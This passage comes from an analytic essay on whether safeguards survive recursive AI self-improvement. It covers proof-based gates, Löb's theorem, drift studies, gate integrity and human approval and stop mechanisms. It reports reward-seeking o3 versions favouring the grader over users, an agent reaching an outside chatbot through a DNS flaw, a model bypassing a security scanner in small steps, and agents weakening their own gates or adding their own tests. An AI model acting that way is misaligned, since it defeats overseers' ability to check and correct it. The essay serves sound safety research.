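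Scrivens also tested the verifier on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, by changing 147,456 weights added for fine-tuning. A changed model counted as safe if its perplexity on held-out text stayed below 32.6, twice the value after fine-tuning. All 50 random changes inside the accepted region were safe, but so were 92 of the 100 changes outside it. The verifier therefore accepted 35.2% of the safe changes tested.

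This is weak evidence about safety, mainly because a model can predict text very well and still help someone plan a crime. The worst change inside the region also raised perplexity by only about 0.05, so the gate accepted changes that hardly affected the model. The sensitivity was again an estimate, and 50 successes alone can't exclude a failure rate of several percent.

Scrivens used a more relevant definition of safety for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7.6 billion parameters. A check with ten prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers found no violations over 200 steps of fine-tuning. With 50 prompts covering five kinds of attack, 20 of the 49 full checks failed, and the final model counted as unsafe. The method of drawing regions was the same both times, but the wider set of prompts exposed problems that the narrower set had missed.

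### Improvements without proofs

A more general kind of verifier accepts proof-carrying changes. Each change must come with a proof that it is an improvement, which a fixed program checks line by line. The Gödel machine is the best-known design of this type. The check always finishes, and it is sound as long as its axioms are true and its rules of proof are valid. This holds even though safe and unsafe changes look alike, because the verifier doesn't predict safety from appearance.

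Moser and colleagues prove that any gate of this type misses infinitely many true improvements. A program could list everything the gate would ever accept by generating all possible proofs one after another. But no program can list all the true improvements. Some changes count as improvements because the present agent would never finish a task, and no general method can establish that a program will run forever. The gate's list must therefore omit some true improvements. If it omitted only finitely many, a program could add them and complete the list, so it must omit infinitely many.

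In practice, a company would lose more improvements for ordinary reasons. A new version of the coding agent might write clearer code, but nobody could prove that it is better because nobody has a mathematical definition of clear code. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, find that today's self-improving systems have replaced proof with statistical estimates and benchmarks.

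The company could combine proof and testing, though. It could require a proof that no edit lets the agent write to the folder that holds its tests, and use ordinary benchmarks to decide whether the edit is worth adopting. A mistake in the benchmarks might then let through an edit that makes the agent worse at its job, but the agent still couldn't write its own tests. The proof would have to cover the whole system after each edit, so that it would catch the earlier pair of edits that were harmless separately but together let the agent add its own tests.

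Someone must first choose which property to prove. "Never writes to this folder" has a precise meaning once engineers have specified how the file system works, but "safe" doesn't. If the company proves the wrong property, the gate will accept harmful changes that come with valid proofs.

### What AI systems can now prove

Until recently, proving anything about a large program took experts years. At the end of 2025, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that this would change. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that AI models are well suited to writing proofs because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that people can verify separately, so they don't need to trust the model or worry that a reviewer shares the model's blind spots.

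Events in 2026 have proved him right. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own, produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages long and took months to check. Claude's version took 11 days and has 13 million lines of Lean, with 29,500 intermediate theorems.

In October Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs, applied the same ability to software. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Compiled code is what a computer runs, so the proofs don't depend on the compiler having translated the programs correctly. According to Smith's *Claude Writes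 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs total 180 million lines, and the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for testing open-source software.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs about entry points, which are small programs that feed test data into a library. The proofs show that these programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. Testing can try only some of those inputs. The proofs average about 750,000 lines per entry point, which is too long for anyone to read. Nobody has to read them, but people do have to read the statement of what Claude proved and the description of the processor and operating system that the proofs assume.

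This is an advance for gates, because a company can now ask for proofs about ordinary software that it could never have afforded before. It is still far from proving an AI safe. The property proved for the libraries was easy to state, because everyone agrees on what a crash is. A language model can run without a memory error and still write a convincing phishing email. Its behaviour depends mostly on its weights, and a proof that the surrounding program never crashes doesn't constrain what the model writes.

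Proofs about weights exist only for systems much smaller than large language models. In Scrivens's experiments, the region guaranteed by mathematics alone had a radius of 0.0090 for a network with 84 weights and 0.00003 for one with 17,408. Calculating a usable guarantee for a large language model remains an open problem. Even if it were solved, the guarantee would cover only the property that someone had defined, such as a limit on perplexity or the right response to each prompt on a list.

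The software around a model is a more promising target for proof. A company could try to prove that the program handling its coding agent's commands blocks every attempt to write to the tests folder. The proof would hold whatever the weights contained and however capable the agent became, as long as all the agent's commands went through that program and the computer behaved as the proof assumed.

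## Whether a restriction survives the changes it governs

A proof about the program that handles an agent's commands covers only that program, so a company that installs a faster one needs a new proof. A self-improving system may produce both the replacement and the argument that it is safe. Logicians have studied whether a system that acts only on proof could accept such an argument, with partly discouraging results. The systems that companies build don't act on proof, so the evidence for them has to come from experiments.

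### Löb's theorem

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) introduced agents that approve building very similar agents, which approve similar agents in turn. These agents are said to "tile" because their design repeats like tiles on a floor. The most straightforward way to define one runs into the Löbian obstacle, named after a theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

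Let T be a consistent system of axioms and rules of proof, strong enough to do arithmetic and to reason about its own proofs. T ⊢ φ means that T proves the statement φ, and □φ is the statement, written inside T, that a proof of φ in T exists. Löb's theorem is:

If T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

In words, T can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" only when it can also prove φ. This is surprising, because the conditional seems to mean only that T won't prove φ if φ is false. But if T could prove this conditional for 0 = 1, it would also prove 0 = 1 and so be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore can't prove that everything it proves is true.

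To derive the theorem, suppose T proves □φ → φ. A standard technique produces a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to □ψ → φ ("if ψ is provable, then φ").

1. If T has a proof of ψ, it can also prove the equivalent sentence □ψ → φ. It can prove □ψ too, by checking the proof it has. Together these give a proof of φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T ⊢ (□ψ → □φ).
2. Adding the assumption □φ → φ gives T ⊢ (□ψ → φ).
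3. That sentence is equivalent to ψ, so T ⊢ ψ.
4. T now has a proof of ψ, so T ⊢ □ψ, and step 2 gives T ⊢ φ.

### Why equal reasoning doesn't bring trust

Suppose a coding agent acts only when it has proved in T that the action is safe. It wants to install a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T but finds proofs faster. Installing the successor is an action, so the agent must first prove that whatever the successor does will be safe.

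The agent knows that the successor will take an action b only after finding a proof in T that b is safe. So if the successor does b, then T proves that b is safe, written □safe(b). To conclude that b really is safe, the agent needs □safe(b) → safe(b). By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that T can already prove safe. The agent therefore has no argument that covers all the successor's possible actions, and it can't approve the successor even though both use the same standard of safety.

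The agent could get round this by predicting and checking each of the successor's actions, but a successor is worth building mainly because it will find things the agent wouldn't. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) turn this into a requirement, the Vingean principle, in work that MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises. The agent has to judge a smarter successor by its general properties, because only an equally smart agent could foresee each of the successor's actions. Reasoning reliably about a successor in this abstract way is called Vingean reflection.

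Memory raises the same difficulty. *Vingean Reflection*, a summary of open problems from a MIRI workshop, describes an agent that runs short of storage and writes a theorem in a notebook. When it reads the note a week later, it can infer that it once proved the theorem but not that the theorem is true, so it has to prove it again.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to give the agent the extra axiom that everything T proves is true. The agent can then approve a successor that uses plain T, but that successor can't approve another one like itself. An agent meant to have ten generations of descendants needs ten layers of such axioms. Each generation has one layer fewer than its maker, so the tenth has none left and can't approve any successor.

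Marcello's waterfall arranges the proof systems so that the chain of trust never ends. An agent with this design trusts its successors but not an exact copy of itself, so it has a reason to rewrite itself whenever it examines its own code. The endless chain also leads to the procrastination paradox. Suppose the agent's goal is that someone eventually presses a button. Today's version proves that tomorrow's version will make sure this happens, so it doesn't press the button. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way. Every version has a proof that the goal will be met, but none presses the button. A later variant, the consistency waterfall, avoids the paradox but still requires the agent to keep changing itself.

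Another design, model polymorphism, avoids both the Löbian obstacle and the paradox by limiting what the agent trusts. The agent accepts that an exact copy will decide safely in future, but not that the copy has decided safely about the agent's current problem. Even if it watches a copy solve that problem, it must redo the work before it can adopt the answer. One commenter on the workshop summary thinks this is right, because some version of the agent ought to have checked each decision instead of passing the responsibility along.

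Model polymorphism also requires strong mathematical assumptions. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) built a limited form of self-trust into HOL4, a program for checking proofs. They assume a large cardinal, an infinite size so great that the usual axioms of mathematics can't prove it exists. They use it to build a model of the program's logic inside that same logic. Whatever the logic proves is true in the model, and they ensure that the statement in question means the same thing inside and outside the model, so it is also true outside. Supporting model polymorphism takes an infinite hierarchy of such cardinals. A company that relied on this would base its safety case on axioms that few engineers can judge.

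*Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) shows that certain agents can tile if they can prove some basic facts about their environment, and that one kind of causal diagram is simple enough for them to do so. A coding agent that works on customers' programs would seldom have such proofs.

### From proof to probability

An agent might instead settle for being fairly confident in its successor. In Paul Christiano's scheme for "probabilistic reflection", an agent assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own probabilities. The workshop summary reports that a probabilistic form of the procrastination paradox also affects this scheme, and that nobody knew whether the scheme avoided the Löbian obstacle.

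*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. It sketches positive results for agents that follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action that an agent would have wanted to commit itself to in advance. In one version, the agent chooses its entire policy at once, covering every situation it might face. If the world rewards only the agent's outward behaviour and not the code behind it, any policy that involves self-modification has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof works, but it avoids the hard part, because the agent settles everything in one calculation beforehand and has no later decisions to trust.

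The other version decides one situation at a time, which is more realistic, but it can fail to coordinate its own choices. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button on two occasions and doesn't remember the first when it reaches the second. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for one of each. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it pressed red on the other occasion, red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4 and green only 0.2 × $10 = $2. It therefore presses red, although green both times would be best, and it has a reason to rewrite itself into an agent that would coordinate. Demski and colleagues have to assume that such problems don't arise, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". Their theorems also show only that the agent doesn't strictly prefer to change, so an indifferent agent might still change.

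### Whether the obstacle matters for trained networks

A language model doesn't prove anything before it acts, so Löb's theorem can't prevent it from building a successor. Fallenstein and Soares thought real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs. They studied proof because it was the best formal model of abstract reasoning available.

In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Christiano doubts that the problem needs separate treatment. People trust their own judgment because it has mostly worked, without needing an axiom that it is reliable. An AI that shared our values and estimated things as well as we do would judge a proposed successor the same way it judges any other uncertain prospect. He also doesn't expect the AI to need near-certainty about each change, as it would if it made billions of them. Ten improvements of 30% each multiply productivity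 by more than thirteen, so a few dozen large changes should make the original designers' work obsolete. If each change has an independent 1% chance of destroying the AI's goals, ten changes carry a risk of about 10%, while a thousand make the loss almost certain.

Christiano also thinks that the errors people should fear, which leave a program working but change its aims, are much rarer than ordinary bugs, and that old versions can catch those that occur by watching new ones operate. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argues that extensive testing combined with intuition isn't enough for systems smarter than people. It also argues against delegating the problem, because a capable agent with incentives to deceive its programmers can't safely do this research for them. Christiano's argument assumes an AI that already shares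 our values and is well calibrated. If either assumption is false, the AI's approval of a successor gives us little reason to trust the successor.

The obstacle still matters for gates that require proofs. A fixed proof checker never has to verify its own soundness, but a company may want to replace it with a faster one. The old checker can't verify that everything the new one accepts is true, but it can verify that the new one accepts only proofs the old one would also accept. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, and people who already trust the old checker can then conclude that what the new one accepts is true. They can't use the same method to approve a checker with stronger axioms, because it would accept proofs that the old one wouldn't.

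### Nearly rational agents

For agents that estimate instead of proving, the best guarantee had been a theorem by Everitt and colleagues. They proved that a perfectly rational agent makes only harmless changes to itself if it judges them by its present goals. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that the theorem fails for imperfectly rational agents. The paper covers agents that sometimes choose a less than optimal action, have slightly wrong values, have an inaccurate model of the world, or discount the future at the wrong rate. Self-modification can make such agents' performance deteriorate exponentially and can gradually misalign an agent that started out aligned.

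A small flaw can grow, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an almost rational agent accepts any option whose value is within 0.1 of the best. Like the earlier chess agent, it has a discount factor of 0.9, so its largest possible total is 10. It considers an edit that does nothing for 44 steps and then makes it useless forever. Seen from today, the loss is at most 10 × 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.097, which is small enough for the agent to accept. At step 44, it loses everything. An agent that couldn't modify itself would have chosen again at that point and lost little. Each extra step of delay allows the eventual damage to be about 11% larger for the same apparent loss today, so the possible damage grows exponentially with the delay.

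This outcome is possible but not typical. An agent that makes random errors has no special tendency to choose the worst edit within its margin. An agent is more likely to find that edit if it is in a competitive setting or searches very large numbers of edits for a high score. The severity of the effect depends on the kind and size of the imperfection, so a company would need to know both before relying on its agent to preserve the agent's own goals.

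### A guard for the gate

People can rely less on the agent's judgment if a gate checks its changes, but then the gate must survive those changes too. Wang and colleagues concede that their Two-Gate rule gives its guarantee only under "gate integrity", which means that either the gate stays fixed or every permitted change to it preserves the same bound on what the agent can reach. Otherwise, an agent that wants a higher score has a reason to weaken the gate. If the agent can change the gate, the gate needs its own protection, which in turn needs protection, and so on. They acknowledge this regress and don't claim to have fully solved it. They list immutability, external enforcement, and a gate on changes to the gate as three forms of protection.

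Making a gate immutable, so that nothing can rewrite it, is the simplest way to protect it from the agent, but it also preserves the gate's mistakes. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes such a mistake in a self-improving system that detects AI-made fakes among medical images. Its acceptance test compared the detector with and without each proposed change. A five-character error in the order of some arguments made the two versions always tie, and every proposal passed for a full batch of runs. The main evaluation used different code, so its scores stayed normal and did not reveal the error. If the test had been immutable, the error could not have been fixed.

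Researchers often keep the gate fixed for a while and then revise it. During the runs in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), nobody changed the model, the software around it or the improvement procedure. Between runs, the researchers made several changes, including a stricter filter on the facts that the system could record and a new rule for episodes in which its vision failed. They class these changes as design work, not self-improvement. People kept control through this work, because they could see what had gone wrong and repair the procedure.

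With external enforcement, the gate runs on separate machines under separate administrators, and people can correct it at any time. Its weakness is that it depends entirely on those people and on the agent having no influence over them. The gate can also fail without anyone changing it. *MedForge-RSI* therefore adds a health check, in which the unchanged version of the detector must reproduce at least 70% of the predictions already known to be correct. If it doesn't, the system treats that round's test as unreliable. *MedForge-RSI* concludes that a verifier should have outside checks and a backup, and be simple enough to audit.

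Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, has built a working system that checks changes to its own rules, including the rules for those checks. The system is a tower of interpreters, which are programs that run other programs. An ordinary program sits at the bottom, the rules for running it sit one level up, and the rules for running those rules sit above them. A program may propose a change to the rules above it, but a gate admits the change only with a proof, written in Lean, that the change meets a policy. The policy can also be changed, but only through the gate one level higher.

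In Amin's demonstration, the policy lets a change give meaning to expressions that had none, but every existing result must stay the same. An expression with a number in front of other numbers, such as (2 3 4), used to be an error. The gate allows a rule that treats it as multiplication, so (2 3 4) becomes 24 while (+ 1 2) is still 3. It blocks a change that would double every numeric result. But the policy would also block a repair. If (+ 1 2) had mistakenly come out as 4, no permitted change at that level could correct it until someone changed the policy.

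The tower doesn't entirely escape the regress, because the proofs at each gate still have to pass a proof checker that nothing in the tower can alter. This again relies on immutability, but the checker is small enough for people to examine thoroughly.

A higher gate that reviews changes to the first gate also protects only the property specified in its policy. In the earlier example of the Two-Gate rule, a margin of 0.02 limited the agent to ten accepted edits. Before making any, the agent could propose cutting the margin to 0.001. The set of predictors it can reach would stay within the same bound, so a higher gate that checks only the bound would approve. The statistical guarantee would still hold, but the limit on accepted edits would rise from 10 to 200, too many for the engineers to study each one as they had planned. Of the three forms of protection, external enforcement is the most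 effective at keeping such decisions with people, and it works best when the part they must trust is as small as Amin's checker.

### Measuring drift

Experiments can show how well restrictions hold up over many rounds of change. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, count improvement as recursive only if what a system keeps from earlier improvements makes its next revision better and the component doing the revising helps produce its own next improvement. They find that the robot studies they reviewed have not yet isolated any gain due to recursion. Most measurements of drift also fall short of this standard, but they are still relevant to whether safeguards last.

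Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) designed the study in *SAHOO* to detect drift. They had Qwen3-8B, a small language model, work through 189 tasks, divided equally among programming, school mathematics and questions that invite common misconceptions. Each task went through up to 20 cycles of improvement. After each cycle, a "goal drift index" combined measures of how far the output had moved in meaning (weighted 0.38), statistical distribution (0.29), structure (0.21) and vocabulary (0.12). They set the weights and a warning threshold of 0.44 from a trial on 18 other tasks. A run stopped if the index passed the threshold, if it broke all its constraints in a cycle, or if it stopped improving.

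| Type of task | Quality before | Quality after | Average drift index | Broken constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

The model kept to its constraints where a program could easily check them, as with valid syntax. It had more trouble with truthfulness, where quality improved least. Fabrication accounted for 91 of the 170 violations and overconfidence for 48. The index rose over time on 68 of the 189 tasks. Sahoo and colleagues suggest stopping after five to seven cycles, since most of the benefit comes early and later gains bring more drift.

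The low averages are less reassuring than they look, partly because the experimenters stopped any run that crossed the threshold. The index also measures changes in output, not in goals. It would register a change in meaning when a model corrects a false answer, but hardly any change when a model adds a small lie in the same style. If the index is a plain weighted sum of scores between 0 and 1, even a complete change of meaning would add only 0.38, too little to set off the alarm alone. The paper also gives two incompatible figures, 27.5% and 91.5%, for the share of tasks that converged. The study is best read as a demonstration of how one might monitor repeated revision, since the procedure for making revisions stayed the same throughout.

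Changes to a model's weights can do more lasting harm. Besides testing memory and tools, Shao and colleagues measured the safety of models before and after self-training, in which a model learns from data or exercises it generates itself. Every model became less safe. One agent avoided phishing websites before self-training but clicked on them freely afterwards. Shao and colleagues conclude that each step of self-training erodes safety a little further, but a before-and-after comparison is better evidence that safety fell than that it fell gradually. The training method itself also did not improve during the experiments.

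Even without self-modification, ordinary training can also weaken the ability to learn, which any later correction depends on. Wang and colleagues cite research on "loss of plasticity", in which neural networks trained on one thing after another become worse at learning from new experience. They worry that an agent able to edit its own learning rule could make the loss worse.

### Checks that stop catching failures

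Some of the clearest evidence that individually safe changes can do harm together comes from *MedForge-RSI*. In the tenth round of one run, the system accepted seven changes at once, each of which was safe alone. Afterwards the detector recognised 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes, and ten more rounds of improvement didn't fix this. The researchers' remedy is to reject an entire batch if it markedly changes the detector's success on either real or fake images. In 40 rounds, the new check never rejected a batch wrongly.

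*ReSkill* (2026) reports on a robot that improved its own programs for ten manipulation tasks, such as stacking blocks and putting away tools. Average success rose from 30.0% to 86.2%, and the hardest tasks took 25 to 69 versions of the program. The system checked each step of a task as it went. Late in the work on putting away tools, the robot succeeded in 176 of 202 attempts, and 24 of the 26 failures had passed these checks.

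The checks therefore missed 92% of the remaining failures. If all the successful attempts also passed, 176 of the 200 passes (88%) were still correct, but a gate that relied on these checks would have had almost nothing left to reject. This can happen without any deception, because the robot fixes the failures that the checks detect, and the ones they can't detect remain. A check can lose most of its value this way even if its code never changes. Making the checks immutable and enforcing them externally doesn't prevent this, so people have to keep comparing the checks with real outcomes.

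A gate can also accept many changes that don't improve the system. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) followed a robot system through 123 rounds, in which 57 changes to its skills passed every test. The system failed the refrigerator task in all 486 attempts and the cabinet task in all 256, and it completed the sink task in 14 of 230. In one stretch of the run, it promoted 22 candidates that had neither won nor lost any comparison with the versions they replaced. When the researchers repeated tests in which two versions had given different results, 16 of the 36 differences disappeared. None of this was dangerous, but it resembles the construction in which an agent passes every timed test and ends up half as capable.

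### Training that favours the grader

Measurements so far don't settle whether a system comes to aim at the gate itself. Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for something close to this in ordinary training. A reward-seeking model does whatever it believes its grader rewards, so its behaviour should change when that belief changes. But if researchers convince a model that its grader prefers one way of writing a loop, and the model starts writing loops that way, it may be pleasing the grader, or it may have inferred that the user prefers that style too.

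Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained these versions further on invented documents that stated as fact that the grader rewards one thing and the users or developers want another. They didn't put this information in a prompt because the model might have recognised a test. Later versions more often chose what the grader rewarded over what the users or developers wanted.

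This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can shift what a model aims at while people see only a rising score. Even if a later version had absorbed the documents better, that alone wouldn't explain why it favoured the grader over the user. The result comes from one run, though, and safety training might reduce the effect. People also designed and ran the training, so it isn't an experiment on self-improvement. Its relevance to gates rests on the inference that a model that has learned to please graders would have reason to treat the gate as another grader.

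The experiments differ in what changed from one round to the next:

| Experiment | What changed | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sahoo and colleagues | Output on each task | Repeated revision by a fixed procedure |
| Shao and colleagues, self-training | Model weights | Safety before and after self-training |
| *MedForge-RSI* | The fake-image detector | Many rounds of self-improvement under a gate |
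| *ReSkill* | Robot programs | Many rounds of self-improvement under local checks |
| *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* | Robot skills | Many rounds of self-improvement under a gate |
| Højmark and colleagues | Model weights | Ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Roesner and Kohno, on Hyperagents | The agent and its method of improvement | Recursive self-improvement with contaminated feedback |

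Only the last tests a system that can rewrite its own method of improvement, and in that test the insecure instruction remained after further improvement on clean data. Pu and colleagues find that studies of such systems focus mainly on gains in capability, and much less on whether constraints hold or people can still intervene. They propose that researchers take one version of a system and continue it twice with the same budget, once with its old method of improvement and once with the revised one. If researchers also tested both lines for broken constraints and for how well corrections worked, they could tell whether a safeguard weakened because of the new method or would have weakened anyway.

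## Whether human approval keeps people in charge

External enforcement leaves the final decision to people. The restriction people propose most often is that every improvement step needs human approval. An engineer can then reject a change that would pass every automated check, or approve a good one that nobody could prove safe. Whether this keeps people in charge depends on what they can see when they decide and whether they can accept the consequences of refusing.

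### From a red line to company rules

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings about extreme risks from AI. They agreed on several red lines, including one against any AI system copying or improving itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This also covers an AI that builds new systems of similar or greater ability. The red line applies to every improvement, but the scientists did not say who should give approval or what that person should see first. Because it requires human assistance as well as approval, it rules out an AI that does all the work of building its successor and then asks for approval.

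AI companies are moving away from using AI only to assist people. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that AI now leads 26% of the company's AI research and development. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) reports an OpenAI employee's account that the company has largely automated the training of experimental models, and that people direct the experiments while AI systems run them.

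Human approval has survived in narrower forms. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, sets out OpenAI's position that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe, and that automated AI researchers should work under human supervision. This position allows an AI to make many changes that no person approves individually, and it leaves open who decides when full autonomy is safe. Lehane acknowledges that the leading companies largely set their own rules for such risks, and he asks Congress for mandatory rules.

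The Chinese commentary *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (虎嗅网, 2026) proposes rules that tighten as AI takes over more of the work. Ordinary research assistance would need no special limits. A system that does most of the research would need a licence and continuous audits, and developers could not build a fully self-improving one without supervision. People would also have to approve all major changes before deployment. The 2024 line did not include the word "major". Adding it makes the rule more practical, but someone has to decide which changes count.

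The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, has started a project on that problem with an initial grant of $875,000. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to distinguish routine AI development from true self-improvement, and which arrangements call for stronger safeguards. Such thresholds would determine when people step in, but what evidence those people should see would still need separate rules. The Institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* finds no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause. The Institute expects self-improvement to build up through many advances in models, tools and the software that coordinates agents, so a threshold that applied only to new models could miss much of it.

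### What OpenAI's reviewers have to go on

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided the handling of a model into research, deployment to staff and deployment to customers. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes a further decision within the research stage, requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI would like this documentation to become a full safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence like those used in aviation, but calls that an aspiration. Several senior leaders would review the documentation, and each could veto the run, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026).

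| What people decide | What they have to go on |
|---|---|
| Whether to continue a training run | Structured safety documentation |
| Whether staff may use the model | Tests of its alignment and of how easily people can monitor it, including replays of past coding work |
| Whether to release it | Further safety tests, alerts from internal use and, for the most capable models, outside testing |
| Whether to stop a research job | Monitoring alerts |

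The decision whether to let staff use the model matters most for self-improvement. During research, the model works in isolation. Once staff use it for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, OpenAI's source code and its internal infrastructure, so it can affect the systems that will build its successor. From then on, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment, and fewer other barriers remain if a reviewer misjudges the alignment tests.

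These reviews also leave the final decision to the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. The leaders have commercial reasons to go ahead. The September guidelines are meant to counter this by making the leaders in charge of a run answerable for its safety documentation, including in their performance reviews. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes another check, in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

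### Stopping a job

Approval given in advance can be wrong, so people also need a way to stop what they have approved. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, or if the system itself fails. The system acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers don't have to build an off switch into each program.

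An incident on 20 September 2026 shows how long the decision can take. An agent in training used a flaw in its environment's DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. If staff spent most of that time working out what was happening, a faster off switch would have saved little time.

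A delay matters more when many agents work at once. OpenAI once ran 10,000 agents together on a mathematical problem. A group that size does 25,000 agent-hours of work in two and a half hours, and about 97 in 35 seconds.

OpenAI has since automated one of these decisions, so a job stops if monitoring detects that a research model has reached the internet. The September guidelines also recommend pausing a run whenever staff fail to acknowledge an urgent alert in time. Both rules make stopping the default, so slow or absent staff delay the AI's work instead of letting it continue. The work stays stopped while people decide whether to restart it.

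### Approval without understanding

Conitzer objects that approval can become empty even when people formally control every step. They may gradually lose track of what the AI is doing but let it continue because the AI argues that it is safe. He compares them to a judge deciding whether to grant bail to someone whom an opaque AI system has labelled "high-risk", and asks whether the judge will ever go against the label. If experienced judges defer to a fairly simple system on a familiar question, people will find it much harder to resist a superhuman AI arguing for an even more capable successor.

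He gives no data on how often judges defer, so the example mainly makes his argument plausible. But occasional refusals wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose an AI proposes 100 successors, five of which are dangerous, and the approver can't tell which. To show that she is in charge, she refuses ten at random. On average, 4.5 of the 90 she approves are dangerous, the same 5% as before. Her refusals slow the process without making each approved successor any safer.

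How far people can judge a proposal depends on what self-improvement produces, and Conitzer describes three levels of outcome:

- **A stronger version of today's AI.** It hacks systems and proves theorems far more easily, but affects the physical world only through connections that already exist.
- **AI that acts directly in the physical world.** It might run robot factories, build new ones and send out space probes, while still reasoning in terms that people understand.
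- **AI that people cannot follow.** It thinks about the world in a fundamentally different way, and people see things changing without understanding what is happening.

At the first level, approvers can ask for concrete evidence, such as whether essential computer systems withstand the new model's attacks. At the second, mistakes are harder to reverse, though an honest AI could still explain its plans. At the third, even an AI that wanted guidance couldn't get much from its approvers. Conitzer compares this to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can express a preference about dinner, but not about anything relevant to choosing a country.

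Conitzer doubts the view that human intelligence is universal and that people could therefore understand anything with enough time. An alien with poor intuition about mechanics might correctly predict the result of every experiment people showed it and still never think of the wheel. People deciding whether to approve an AI's successor could likewise predict its behavior correctly in every test and never think of the use that makes it dangerous.

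At an October 2026 event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, Conitzer saw how little people agree on what approvers should demand. His working group tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement should go ahead. One person declined to take part because he couldn't imagine a reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions that ranged from fixing security flaws to making sure the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the conditions varied so much because people had different levels of outcome in mind.

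### Making proposals easier to judge

Defenders of approval can reply that people should slow the process until they can keep up. At present, the amount of agent work is growing faster than the number of people supervising it. Ginns and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that agent workdays per researcher rose elevenfold in five months of 2026. If a researcher spends as many hours reviewing as before, each day of agent work gets one-eleventh as much review time. Slowing down would restore some of that time. It would help most at Conitzer's first two levels, where people could understand a proposal if they had time. At the third level, extra time would help only if Conitzer is wrong about the limits of human understanding.

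Smaller changes are easier to understand and usually easier to undo, but people can approve every change without approving the combined result. OpenAI describes a model that bypassed a security scanner through steps that could each look acceptable, although together they produced an outcome nobody would have approved. Approvers therefore also need to compare the whole system with the last version that people examined thoroughly.

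Ginns and colleagues would have people focus on the changes that are hardest to reverse. An AI doing research would work in isolation and act only through a gateway. The gateway would be ordinary software that records every action, allows only approved operations and can stop them immediately. People would sort the expected actions into risk tiers before each project. Routine work could proceed at full speed. A change to the training process for the next model, or to the tests it must pass, would need a written case and human approval. Creating or promoting a successor would always need a person's signature.

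Two AI monitors would help with the reviewing. One, from the research model's developer, would check every action before it took effect. The other, from a rival developer, would check every action that wasn't routine and samples of those that were. Ginns and colleagues require the rival's monitor because the developer's own might share the research model's blind spots or collude with it. How much the second monitor helps depends on how often it catches what the first one misses. It adds nothing if both have the same blind spots, but if each misses one bad change in ten and their mistakes are independent, only one in a hundred gets past both.

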